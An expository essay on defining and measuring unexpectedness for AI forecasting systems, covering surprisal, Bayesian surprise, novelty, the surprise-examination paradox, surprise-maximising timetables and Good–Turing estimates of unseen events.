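# Can AI systems anticipate unexpected events, and how is unexpectedness tested?

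## What it means for an event to be unexpected

An event is unexpected if somebody's beliefs implied that it was unlikely or impossible. People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to forecast storms and wars, recognise objects in photographs and drive cars, and in each of these jobs the most damaging events are often ones that nobody expected. Engineers make such systems mostly by machine learning, in which they adjust a program until its outputs fit many past examples, called the training data. The program's predictions are based on those examples, so it is hard to see how it could anticipate something they don't include. Testing whether it can requires a definition of "unexpected", and the statisticians, psychologists and philosophers who have proposed definitions disagree even about cases as simple as a coin toss.

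An event is unexpected only relative to a particular observer. Suppose a program predicts the output of a region's solar panels an hour ahead, and its five years of training data include no solar eclipse. One clear morning, an eclipse halves the output. The program had rated such a drop as close to impossible, because no clear morning in its training data looked like it. Astronomers had known for decades, to the minute, when the eclipse would happen. The program's designers knew that eclipses happen but did not think of them when they chose the data. Most of the public heard about this one on the news the night before. Any test of unexpectedness therefore has to name a reference observer, which is the person, model or dataset against which an event is judged unexpected.

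The same event can be unexpected to some members of the public and not to others, because they know different things. In *Human Perception of Surprise*, Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked 106 online workers which facts about a topic surprised them and which they already knew. People who knew a fact were much less likely to find it surprising, but their assumptions also mattered. Some participants thought it obvious that *People* magazine had named Sandra Bullock the most beautiful woman of 2015, while one was surprised because of her age. Some facts surprised nearly everyone. Of the 13 people who ranked facts about human-animal hybrids, 10 ranked the one about furry fandom as the most surprising.

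The observer for whom an event is unexpected can also be a model. In *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, Bunescu and Uduehi (2022) examined whether unexpected words distinguish jokes and fresh metaphors. To do this, they first had to choose a "reference reader", and they chose language models, including BERT. Common metaphors such as "leap of faith" had very probably appeared many times in BERT's training text, so Bunescu and Uduehi used web searches to remove common phrases from their test material and keep rare ones.

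### Three families of measures

An observer's surprise can be quantified in many ways. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions from neuroscience and machine learning and groups them by how much of the observer's belief each one uses.

Observation-mismatch measures use the least information about the observer's expectations. They reduce those expectations to a single guess and calculate the distance between the guess and what happened. If the guess for a 20-sided die is the average roll, 10.5, then a 20 is off by 9.5 and a 10 by 0.5, although the two rolls are equally probable.

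Probabilistic-mismatch measures look only at the probability that the observer gave to the actual outcome. The best known is surprisal, or Shannon surprise:

surprisal of x = −log₂ P(x)

Surprisal calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits, and each additional bit means the event is half as likely. *Examples of Surprisal*, a web page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives values of one bit for calling a coin toss correctly and about 24 bits for winning a lottery.

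Belief-mismatch measures need everything: the observer's rival explanations of the world and the probability it gives to each. Bayesian surprise belongs to this family. It measures how far an observation moves those probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

Bayesian surprise = Σ after(h) × log₂ [ after(h) / before(h) ]

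Here h runs over the explanations, before(h) is the probability the observer gave h before the observation, and after(h) is the probability of h after updating on the observation with Bayes' rule. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* notes that some neuroscientists prefer to call this quantity "model updating" and keep the word "surprise" for surprisal.

The families are not always distinct. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one always rises when the other does, because no experiment relating surprise to behaviour or brain activity could then tell them apart. Surprisal and 1 − P(x) are indistinguishable in this sense, but a small example can show that surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ.

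### A coin and a die

Suppose the observer holds a coin that is two-headed with probability 0.9 and fair with probability 0.1, and it lands tails. The probability of tails was 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the surprisal is −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits. Because a two-headed coin cannot land tails, the observer's belief that the coin is fair rises from 0.1 to 1, and the Bayesian surprise is 1 × log₂ (1 / 0.1) = 3.32 bits.

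Now the observer rolls a 20-sided die that it knows to be fair, and gets a 7. The probability was again 0.05 and the surprisal again 4.32 bits. But the Bayesian surprise is zero, because the only possible explanation was the fair die, and its probability was 1 both before and after the roll.

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives an identity that accounts for the difference. Surprisal equals Bayesian surprise plus the uncertainty that would remain for an observer who already held the updated beliefs. For the coin, 3.32 bits come from learning what kind of coin it was, and the other 1 bit remains because a fair coin was equally likely to land heads. For the die, Bayesian surprise is 0, and all 4.32 bits come from chance. When the possible outcomes are countable, Bayesian surprise therefore never exceeds surprisal.

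Bayesian surprise can correctly be computed in either of two directions, but a value is hard to interpret unless its direction is stated. The figure of 3.32 bits measures the beliefs after the toss relative to those before it. Modirshanechi and colleagues, following earlier work, define Bayesian surprise the other way round, as the beliefs before an observation relative to those after it. On that definition the coin gives infinity, because the formula divides the 0.9 that the observer had placed on "two-headed" by the zero that is left. Chhibber and colleagues mention both forms.

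In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) retell the standard example of a television screen full of static, which is like the die on a larger scale. Each frame of random dots is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so its surprisal is huge. But viewers soon get bored, because after a while no frame changes what they believe.

### Why improbable is not the same as surprising

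Toss a fair coin 20 times and write down the result. Whatever the sequence is, its probability was about one in a million, so an event with 20 bits of surprisal was certain to occur. The American mathematician Warren Weaver made the same point in 1948 about bridge. There are more than 635 billion possible hands of thirteen cards, all equally likely, and nobody gasps on picking one up. What makes an outcome surprising, Weaver argued, is that it was improbable compared with the alternatives. His surprise index puts this into a formula:

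surprise index of x = (Σ pᵢ²) / P(x)

The numerator is the sum of the outcomes' squared probabilities, which is the average probability of whatever occurs. If every outcome is equally likely, the index is 1, however many outcomes there are. *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) contrasts this with the number of legs on a person picked at random. Nearly everyone has two, so the index is about 1 for two legs and large for any other number.

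Raw surprisal can be badly misleading for counts of events. If a switchboard receives calls at random, averaging 100 an hour, no count is more likely than exactly 100, yet its probability is only 4%. Its surprisal is 4.65 bits, more than that of the tails above. Its surprise index is 0.7, compared with roughly 1,000 for an hour with 140 calls.

Weaver's index has a limitation too, which a third object illustrates. The object is a weighted coin, and the observer knows for certain that it lands tails one time in twenty.

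| Event | Surprisal | Weaver's index | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails from the coin that is probably two-headed | 4.32 bits | 18.1 | 3.32 bits |
| A 7 from the fair 20-sided die | 4.32 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Tails from the coin with a known 5% chance of tails | 4.32 bits | 18.1 | 0 bits |

Weaver's index separates the die from the coins, but it does not distinguish an observer who has just learned something from one who has only seen a rare event happen as expected.

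Surprisal is still useful. Bunescu and Uduehi started from Weaver's objection and built several measures that compare a word's probability with those of alternative words. In tests on jokes and metaphors, surprisal alone identified the creative wording at least as well as any of the other measures, and a combination of measures did best.

A fair coin is exactly as likely to land heads twenty times in a row as to produce any other sequence of twenty flips, but few observers are perfectly sure that a coin is fair. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at one in a million. After twenty heads, that chance rises to 51%, and the Bayesian surprise is 9.2 bits. A jumbled sequence only confirms what the observer already thought, so its Bayesian surprise is about a millionth of a bit. However, the twenty heads have a lower surprisal than the jumbled sequence, at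 19 bits compared with 20.

Surprise also depends on how firmly the observer holds its beliefs. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) describes three colleagues waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. All three give the second candidate a probability of 0.25. One of them has good information and is fairly sure that the first candidate will win. Another knows nothing, does not care, and rates all four as equally likely. When the second candidate gets the job, the surprisal is two bits for everybody, but it seems wrong to call the committed colleague and the indifferent one equally surprised. The paper proposes a belief-mismatch measure that rises with the observer's commitment, so the indifferent colleague is less surprised by this measure.

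Some philosophers doubt that low probability is enough to make an event surprising. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman discuss a Tennessee couple, the Robinsons, who won a real lottery at odds of 292 million to one, a surprisal of about 28 bits. The win astonishes the Robinsons' friends but doesn't surprise a stranger, because some such couple was going to win. Baras and Na'aman conclude that a surprising fact must be both unexpected and significant to the observer, whether personally, morally, aesthetically or because it upsets other beliefs. They are writing about when the emotion of surprise is fitting, which is a narrower matter than unexpectedness, but their argument is relevant to test design because surprisal doesn't measure how much an event matters. The people running a test therefore have to decide which improbable events are worth anticipating.

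They also point out that the sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + …, whose digits follow the Fibonacci sequence, equals 1/89. In probability theory, a mathematical truth has a probability of 1 and so a surprisal of zero, yet this one surprises most people. An observer can have all the information it needs and still not have worked out what follows from it.

### Novelty

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise both compare an observation with a prediction, whereas novelty compares it with memory. An observation is novel if it is unlike anything the observer has met, whatever probability the observer gave it. Barto and colleagues complain that researchers use "surprise" and "novelty" interchangeably. Their example is a car door that stays locked after the driver has pressed the unlock button, which is surprising but not novel, because every driver has seen a locked door before.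 Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, give the opposite example of a kitchen without a fridge, which is novel but not surprising if you know that your flatmate has sent the fridge away for repair.

Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the two come apart. Twelve people clicked their way through a network of ten images, with four choices at each, in search of an eleventh image that was the goal. The researchers scored the novelty of each image by how rarely the participant had met it:

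novelty of s = −log₂ [ (C(s) + 1) / (t + 11) ]

C(s) is the number of times the participant had seen image s, t is the number of steps so far, and 11 is the number of images. After 100 steps, an unseen image has a novelty of 6.8 bits and one seen 50 times has a novelty of 1.1 bits. Participants took 118 actions on average to reach the goal the first time, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. A tendency to seek novel images explained their search better than a tendency to seek surprise or uncertainty. Later, the researchers swapped two of the images without telling the participants. Both images were familiar by then, so the swap produced surprise but hardly any novelty. In the model that best fitted the participants' choices, the swap made them learn faster.

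Strictly, this formula measures rarity. Something that happened to a person once, years ago, may be rare but still instantly familiar, which is why Barto and colleagues object to treating "novel" as a synonym for "improbable". The formula also has the number 11 built into it, so it can score each of the 11 images in the experiment but not a twelfth.

### Outcomes that were never on the list

The coin that is probably two-headed could also roll into a crack in the floor and come to rest on its edge. Neither of the observer's explanations allowed for that outcome, so its probability was zero. Its surprisal is therefore infinite, and its Bayesian surprise is undefined because Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. The formulas above work well for outcomes the observer included but considered improbable, such as tails, but break down for outcomes the observer never included, such as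 the edge.

One way to handle events missing from the observer's list is to add an entry for "anything else". That makes the surprisal finite, but its value then depends entirely on how much probability the observer set aside, and how much to set aside for things that have never happened is an old problem in statistics. Another way, which Barto and colleagues mention for artificial systems, is to list every possible sensor reading. A camera has a finite number of pixels, so the list would include every picture it could take, even pictures of things for which the system has no category. But even with a complete list, the probabilities of individual items can fail to show that a category was expected. Bunescu and Uduehi ran into this problem with the phrase "an infestation of Congressmen". Every word was on their models' list, and a reader strongly expects some kind of pest, but that expectation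 is divided among so many words for pests that no single word looks expected.

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data or, in some studies, if it lies outside the range of values in that data. Both senses define unexpectedness relative to the dataset. According to Barto and colleagues, a classifier's answers are unreliable for kinds of input that its training examples don't represent, and nearly all statistical methods for detecting such inputs estimate the density of training examples around the new input. The two senses of the term can disagree. On the morning of the eclipse, solar output at half its usual level was well within the range of the data, since output falls lower on cloudy days; only its combination with a clear sky was new. A record-breaking sunny day would lie outside the range but come from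 the same source as the other days. An out-of-distribution input also need not surprise the designers, who often choose such inputs on purpose.

A black swan, in the sense that the essayist Nassim Taleb gave the term, is an event that is a surprise to the observer, has a major effect, and afterwards attracts explanations that make it look as if people could have expected it. The last condition means that nobody can point to a black swan in advance. An examiner who writes one into a test has named it, so it is no longer a surprise to the examiner, though it may still be one to the system under test. (Announcing to the system that a surprise is coming raises a logical puzzle of its own.)

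A gray swan is an event that is physically possible and foreseeable in kind but absent from the record. Ricci and Sheng (2017), in *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*, discuss the collapse of a Hawaiian volcano's flank into the sea, which is a good candidate, although they do not label it one. Computer models suggest that such a collapse could send waves hundreds of metres high across the Pacific, which might destroy a large part of New Zealand. One tsunami risk study left these collapses out because they recur at intervals well beyond the 2,500 years it covered. A few centuries of written history would be unlikely to include one, but anyone who knows the physics can foresee the possibility. Ricci and Sheng use "gray swan" more loosely, for catastrophes that have both a theory and some historical data behind them. They rate these as moderately predictable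 and black swans as the least predictable.

### Forecasting, flagging and allowing for

"Anticipating" an unexpected event can mean three different tasks, and the solar program could succeed at any one of them while failing at the others. One task is forecasting. To forecast the eclipse, the program would have to assign a probability the day before to output falling by half between ten and eleven o'clock, which requires the event to be on its list of possible events. A single forecast proves little, so graders need many to check whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

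The program can flag the eclipse without any information about eclipses. It only has to signal, as the readings come in, that half the usual output under a clear sky is unlike anything in its data and that its next prediction should be trusted less. The flag comes during or after the event, so its value depends on how much time is left to act. It is also useless if the program flags every passing cloud.

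The program or its operators would allow for the eclipse by keeping some probability, or some spare generating capacity, in reserve for sudden drops whose cause nobody has named. Only this one of the three offers any protection beforehand against an outcome that was never on the list. It is also the hardest to grade, because if reserve capacity sits idle for ten years, nobody can tell from that whether keeping it was prudent or wasteful.

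## The surprise examination and other announced surprises

A teacher tells a class that there will be an exam one day next week, between Monday and Friday, and that it will be a surprise, meaning that on the evening before, the students will not know it is coming the next day. The students object that this is impossible.

Suppose, the students argue, that the exam is on Friday. By Thursday evening only Friday will be left, so they will know the exam is coming and it will not surprise them. The exam therefore cannot be on Friday. Now suppose it is on Thursday. With Friday already ruled out, they will know on Wednesday evening that the exam is the next day, so it cannot be on Thursday either. The same reasoning then rules out Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday in turn. The students conclude that there can be no surprise exam and stop revising. On Wednesday the teacher hands out the exam, and nobody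 expected it, as the teacher had promised.

In other versions, a prisoner awaits a hanging or a town awaits a drill. By 1998, philosophers and mathematicians had published nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle, according to Chow's *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (1998). Most people immediately feel that the students have made an obvious mistake, but they disagree about what it is.

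Reasoning backwards from the last day can be sound. Chow compares the puzzle with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate, and each does better in that round by defecting. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because there is no later cooperation to protect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Game theorists can prove a precise version of this conclusion without contradiction, though many people dislike it. But Wednesday's exam contradicts the students' conclusion, so the mistake probably lies in what they assumed about surprise or about their own knowledge.

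### What "surprise" has to mean for the argument to work

The students treat an exam as unsurprising if they could have deduced its date beforehand. Chow considers three possible sets of premises for that deduction.

If the students may use no premises, they can never deduce the date, so any exam is a surprise and they cannot begin their argument.

Suppose instead that the students may use only one premise, that an exam will take place during the week. If there has been no exam by Thursday evening, they can deduce that it will be on Friday, so a Friday exam would not be a surprise. But on Wednesday evening both Thursday and Friday are still possible, because ruling out Friday would require the teacher's promise of a surprise, which is not among their premises. A Thursday exam would therefore be a surprise, and the teacher can keep the promise on any of the first four days.

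The students can eliminate every day only if they may use the whole announcement as a premise, including the promise of surprise. The announcement then makes a claim about what follows from itself: "There will be an exam next week, and you will not be able to deduce its date beforehand from this announcement."

Self-reference isn't always illegitimate. The logician Kurt Gödel had found a way to number the sentences of a formal language so that a sentence can refer to its own number, and in 1964 Frederic Fitch used this technique to write an exact version of the announcement for a two-day week. Chow sets out the construction. Call the announcement S. It is true if exactly one of these two clauses is true:

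- **Day-one clause:** the exam is on day one, and "if S, then the exam is on day one" is unprovable.
- **Day-two clause:** the exam is on day two, and "if S, and there is no exam on day one, then the exam is on day two" is unprovable.

Suppose S is true and there is no exam on day one. The day-one clause is then false, so the day-two clause must be true, and the exam is on day two. But this reasoning proves the statement that must be unprovable for the day-two clause to hold, so the day-two clause is false. Therefore, if S is true, the day-one clause must be true, and the exam is on day one. This proves the statement that must be unprovable for the day-one clause to hold, so that clause is also false, and S is false whatever the teacher does.

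Fitch's proof seems to show that the teacher's announcement is contradictory, which is odd, because the announcement came true and a contradiction cannot. Chow replies that the teacher never meant S. Only the students' argument requires that interpretation. The statement that came true on Wednesday was something like "you will be psychologically surprised", which nobody can use to eliminate any days.

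Another objection is that a surprise exam causes no paradox if the teacher doesn't announce it, so a purely logical analysis must be overlooking the act of announcing. Chow answers that the act changes the content of what the teacher promises. The teacher is now promising an exam that will surprise the students even though they have been warned, and the self-reference in S captures this.

It is also doubtful that the students could learn anything from a proof based on S. Anything follows from a contradiction, so on Tuesday evening they can prove both that the exam is on Wednesday and that it is not. *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010) concludes that being able to prove something from S does not amount to knowing it, and that S is therefore a poor translation of what the teacher said. Nowik (2014), in *Resolution of the Surprise Exam Paradox*, makes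 a similar point in ordinary language. The students count an exam as unsurprising whenever they can prove that it must be today, even if they can also prove that it can't be, and even if the same kind of proof failed on Monday and Tuesday. The Wednesday exam was therefore a surprise only in the everyday sense, which the students had not been using.

### What the students can know

Many philosophers prefer to define the surprise directly in terms of knowledge. Chow gives a two-day version in which the teacher promises that the exam will be on day one or day two, and that the students will not know on the evening before that it is the next day. The students' argument then relies on four assumptions:

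- They know whatever follows from things they know.
- They know all the truths of logic.
- Nobody can know something false.
- They know at the start that they will still know the announcement on the evening before day two.

Suppose the exam is on day two. On the evening before, the students know there was no exam on day one. If they still know the announcement, they can work out that the exam is the next day, which contradicts the promise. So if they still know the announcement that evening, the exam is not on day two. This follows from logic, so they know it from the start. They also know from the start, by the last assumption, that they will still know the announcement, so they already know the exam is not on day two. They therefore know it must be on day one, which breaks the promise again. So the four assumptions cannot all be true. Chow thinks pointing this out is enough to dissolve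 the paradox, but many philosophers have wanted to know which assumption to give up.

D. J. O'Connor published the first reaction to the puzzle in 1948 and sided with the students. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, he compared the announcement to "I am not speaking now", which is consistent but which nobody can truthfully say aloud. On this view, the teacher could have given a surprise exam, but not after announcing it. The obvious objection is that the students were still surprised, because the announcement told them that an exam was coming but left them uncertain about the day.

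W. V. O. Quine argued in 1953 that the students do not know that the announcement is true, and that their reasoning refutes only the assumption that they do. If they don't know it, then even on Thursday evening they don't know that there will be an exam on Friday, so an exam on any day would be a surprise. But teachers' announcements normally do give students knowledge, such as what the lectures will cover and how the grading works. It seems excessive to deny students all knowledge of the future in order to deny them this piece of it. Kim and Vasudevan note in *How to Expect a Surprising Exam* that the philosopher Saul Kripke criticised Quine on these grounds.

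Roy Sorensen holds that the students know the announcement at first but could lose that knowledge later. His solution is based on what he calls blindspots, which are sentences that may be true but that a particular person cannot know. "It is raining, but John does not know that it is raining" is a blindspot for John. Anybody else can know it, but if John knew it, he would know that it was raining, and the sentence would be false. If the week is cut to a single day, the teacher's announcement becomes "There will be an exam tomorrow, but you do not know that," which is a blindspot for the students.

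In a five-day week, the announcement is equivalent to five blindspots (statements that can be true but that the students cannot know) joined by "or": the exam is on Monday and the students don't know this beforehand, or it is on Tuesday and they don't know this beforehand, and so on. On Sunday the students can know that one of the five is true without knowing which. If Thursday evening comes without an exam, only the Friday statement is left, and the students cannot know it. They have forgotten nothing, and the teacher has given no sign of being unreliable, but they no longer know that the announcement is true. An exam on Friday would therefore surprise them, so their elimination argument fails at its first step, which is ruling out Friday.

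Sorensen's solution avoids the objection to Quine, but it makes knowledge depend on who the knower is. If the teacher's colleagues heard the same announcement and there has been no exam by Thursday evening, they can correctly infer that it is on Friday, because the teacher promised to surprise the students, not them. The students have the same evidence and reason just as well, yet they must not draw the same inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such consequences anomalies and looks to other puzzles about changing one's beliefs for independent support.

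Other philosophers blame the assumption that the students will remember the announcement, or the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Sorensen devised a variant that casts doubt on both diagnoses. Five students stand in a line, each able to see only the backs of those in front. The teacher sticks a gold star on one back and silver stars on the other four, and announces that the student with the gold star must take an exam and will not know it until the line breaks up. If the student at the rear had the gold star, they would see four silver stars and know they had it, so the students can rule out the rear. They can then rule out the next place in the same way, and so on up to the front. The puzzle remains even though nobody has to remember anything from one day to the next.

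No resolution is generally accepted. Chow observed that researchers had not agreed on how to formulate the paradox, and suggested that several formulations might be equally fair, each with its own solution. Logicians are still working on the underlying problem. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) proves a theorem that connects truths an agent cannot know with announcements that refute themselves.

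### Predictions that defeat themselves

The teacher in the paradox can follow the students' reasoning and choose the date accordingly. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, asked whether someone who does this could be unpredictable in principle. He started from predictions that fail because people learn of them. For example, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another crash, takes more care, and never crashes again.

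A forecaster can sometimes allow for this effect. Suppose that 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point above 50 in a published forecast lowers the candidate's share by half a point. A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the candidate will get 55%, but a published forecast of 56.7% will be right. The economist Herbert Simon had shown that such self-consistent forecasts exist under certain conditions, but Scriven pointed out that the conditions can fail in ordinary elections. Suppose the candidate would get 54%, but supporters who make up 6% of the electorate will desert if a forecast shows the candidate winning. Any published forecast of the winner will then be wrong, because the candidate gets 48% and loses if the pollster predicts a win, but gets 54% and wins if the pollster predicts a loss.

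The pollster could still make a correct forecast and keep it secret. Scriven's main argument describes a case in which secrecy doesn't help. Later writers call its two characters Predictor and Avoider. Avoider must choose one of several options and cares more about proving Predictor wrong than about which option it gets. Avoider also has all of Predictor's information and enough time and computing power to work out what follows from it.

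Suppose this information implies that Avoider will pick a particular option, and that the prediction is correct. Avoider can do the same calculation, discover the prediction and pick something else. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the supposition. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. Working out the answer and then reversing it doesn't help Predictor, because Avoider will duplicate whatever prediction Predictor settles on. Predictor can still make a vaguer prediction. If there are a hundred options, it is fairly safe to say that Avoider won't choose number 37. Scriven argues that a prediction in this situation can be specific or reliable but not both. He thought the result applied to machines as well as people, since it is simple to program a computer to calculate what somebody has predicted and do the opposite.

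In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosophers Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise. Predictor has to calculate what Avoider will do, and Avoider's behaviour depends on calculating what Predictor will do, so the more computing either does, the more the other needs. Scriven had assumed that there are amounts of computing with which both can finish. Perhaps a powerful enough predictor can finish against any given avoider, and a powerful enough avoider against any given predictor, but it does not follow that both can finish against each other. If only Predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds. If Predictor runs out of time, the failure shows only that this predictor needed a bigger computer.

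Scriven could try giving Avoider unlimited computing power, but then Predictor could have it too, and the two would calculate forever unless Scriven's hidden premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson refuse to accept endless calculation as possible even in principle. They accept that for every possible predictor there is some avoider it cannot predict, but they deny that there is a single avoider whom no predictor could predict. Their objection works against Scriven's strong conclusion, but the weaker one they accept is still a problem for anyone trying to build a forecaster that no opponent can outwit.

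A teacher can surprise a class without out-calculating it. Scriven notes that Avoider can also choose at random, for example with a quantum device, which leaves Predictor a one-in-n chance of guessing correctly among n options. Choosing the day at random makes the surprise measurable, but it doesn't settle the logical puzzle, because the draw might produce Friday.

### The most surprising timetable

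Surprisal, unlike knowledge, comes in degrees. Suppose the teacher picks one of the five days uniformly at random, and the students know this. On Monday morning, the chance of an exam that day is 1/5. If there has been no exam yet, the chance rises to 1/4 on Tuesday morning, 1/3 on Wednesday, 1/2 on Thursday and 1 on Friday. The surprisal of the exam therefore falls from 2.32 bits on Monday to zero on Friday, and averages 1.38 bits over the five equally likely days.

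Karl Narveson, whose unpublished idea Chow reports, asked which probabilities would make the average as large as possible. The two-day week is the simplest case. Suppose the teacher gives the exam on day one with probability x and otherwise on day two, when it will surprise nobody. With natural logarithms, the expected surprisal is

x × (−ln x)

The expected surprisal, −x ln x, is small if x, the probability of an exam on day one, is close to 1, because the students expect the exam that day. It is also small if x is close to 0, because the surprising exam hardly ever happens. It is largest where its slope, −ln x − 1, is zero, which is at x = 1/e, or about 0.368. The expected surprisal is then also 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits. Choosing the day by a fair coin toss would give 0.50 bits.

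Longer weeks can be built up by adding one day at a time to the front. Let V be the best expected surprisal that the teacher can achieve over the days already planned. If the exam is on the new first day with probability x, the expected surprisal for the longer week is

x × (−ln x) + (1 − x) × V

The best choice is x = e^−(1+V), which gives a new best value of V + x. On the last day, V is 0. The day before has a chance of e^−1, or 0.368, which raises V to 0.368. The next day back has a chance of e^−1.368, or 0.255, which raises V to 0.623. The two days before that have chances of 0.197 and 0.162, which bring V for the whole five-day week to 0.982, or 1.42 bits.

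Each figure is the chance of an exam that day if there has been none so far. The probability of a Tuesday exam as seen from Sunday is Tuesday's 0.197 multiplied by the 0.838 chance that Monday passes without one.

| Day | Equal probabilities: chance that morning | Surprisal (bits) | Best timetable: probability seen from Sunday | Chance that morning | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 2.63 |
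| Tuesday | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.165 | 0.197 | 2.34 |
| Wednesday | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.171 | 0.255 | 1.97 |
| Thursday | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.184 | 0.368 | 1.44 |
| Friday | 1 | 0 | 0.317 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.38 | | | 1.42 |

Borwein, Borwein and Maréchal published a full solution in 2000 using constrained optimisation, and Borwein (2005) presents it with further results in *Maximizing Surprise*. The probability assigned to each day for the exam always rises through the week. As the number of days grows, the probability of the last day approaches about 2.13 times that of the first. If the exam can instead begin at any moment in a continuous stretch of time, the best timetable makes every moment equally likely. Eshragh (2020), in *Surprise Maximization*, reached the same solution for separate days by working backwards from the two-day case.

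Friday is the most probable day in the best timetable, although a Friday exam is no surprise, because the students stay uncertain from Monday to Thursday only if Friday is a real possibility. If the teacher accepts the students' argument and rules out Friday, an exam that has not happened by Wednesday is certain to fall on Thursday, and the highest achievable average surprise drops to 1.18 bits. Ruling out Thursday as well lowers it to 0.90, ruling out Wednesday lowers it to 0.53, and with only Monday left it is zero. Following the students' elimination is therefore a bad plan for the teacher, because every step reduces the surprise. *To give a surprise exam, use game theory* (1998) treats the teacher and students as opponents in a guessing game and reaches the compatible conclusion that the teacher should not give the last day a probability of zero.

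The best timetable gives only 0.04 bits more surprise on average than equal probabilities, and it is best only for a teacher who cares about the average. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a solution to the unexpected hanging problem*, suggests tossing a coin each morning from Monday to Thursday to decide whether to hold the event that day, and holding it on Friday if it has not happened by then. This lowers the average to 0.94 bits, but the surprise is exactly one bit unless the event falls on Friday, which happens one time in sixteen. Equal probabilities give at least one bit only four times in five. The post also considers counting the surprisal of each day that passes without the event. With equal probabilities, the total is then always 2.32 bits, and if the event falls on Friday, all of it comes from the four days before.

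### Expecting to be surprised

These calculations assume that the students know the timetable, and they allow a Friday exam that breaks the teacher's promise. Kim and Vasudevan ask whether a student can believe the promise itself. They count an exam as surprising only if the student expected not to have it that day. Failing to expect it isn't enough. Nobody expects a fair coin to land heads, for example, but nobody is surprised when it does. They count the student as expecting something if its probability is above some threshold, such as two-thirds.

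Kim and Vasudevan prove that the student cannot be completely certain of a surprise exam. Under Bayes' rule a probability of 1 never falls, so a student who was certain on Sunday would still be certain on Thursday evening, with only Friday left, and the elimination would start again. But the student can consistently think a surprise exam very likely. If a class meets N times and the exam is equally likely on each day, an exam on any day except the last two meets the two-thirds threshold. The probability of a surprise is therefore (N − 2)/N, which is 60% for five days and 93% for thirty. This also explains why the announcement sounds more believable for a long term than for a short week.

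With two possible exam days, the student can still expect a surprise exam, but only by seriously doubting that there will be an exam at all. Kim and Vasudevan give the example of a student who puts 45% on day one, 10% on day two and 45% on no exam. On either morning the student thinks an exam that day is less likely than not, and the total probability of being surprised is 55%. They show that with two days, the student must put the chance of no exam above one in four.

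They compare this student to a writer who believes every statement in their book but admits in the preface that some are probably wrong. The mathematician Raymond Wilder made such an apology for the errors in his 1952 textbook, and a later reprint came with three pages of corrections. Wilder could not have pointed to a particular sentence and said "this one is false, but I believe it". That claim would have been a blindspot for him, but a reviewer could have made it about him.

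Forecasters, whether people or programs, are in the same position. A forecaster cannot consistently believe "there will be an earthquake on Tuesday, and I do not expect one". Someone testing the forecaster can consistently believe that the earthquake will happen and that the forecaster does not expect it. But if the forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% probability, the chance that at least one happens is about 63%, so it should expect to be surprised even though it does not expect any particular disaster.

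## Estimating the chance of something never seen before

If the forecaster's list has 200 independent disasters instead of a hundred, each still with a 1% chance of happening, it should expect about two of them, and the chance of at least one rises to 87%:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.866

This result depends heavily on the disasters being independent. If they fall into 20 groups of ten, and the ten in each group always happen together, the expected number is still two, but the chance of at least one falls to 18%. If one cause produces all 200, the chance falls to 1%.

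This sum covers only disasters on the list. To allow for others, the forecaster needs the total probability of everything it has never seen, which statisticians call the missing mass. The forecaster can estimate this from the sample alone.

### Counting the kinds that appear once

Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 moths, and 30 species appear exactly once in the catch. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is

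n₁ / N = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

where N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

This works because, if the moths are independent draws from one population, each of the 1,000 was equally likely to be caught last. The last moth was new to the naturalist only if no other moth in the catch belonged to its species. Since 30 of the 1,000 moths were the only ones of their species, the estimated chance that the 1,000th was new is 3%. The chance for the 1,001st is almost the same.

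McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* gives a short proof that takes the species one at a time. If a species makes up a share p of the population, the chance that it is missing from N catches and then turns up in the next one is p(1 − p)ᴺ. Its average contribution to n₁/N is p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The two differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare species. For a common species both are nearly zero, because a large catch almost always includes it more than once. Adding up all the species shows that the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/N, or 0.1 percentage points for the moths.

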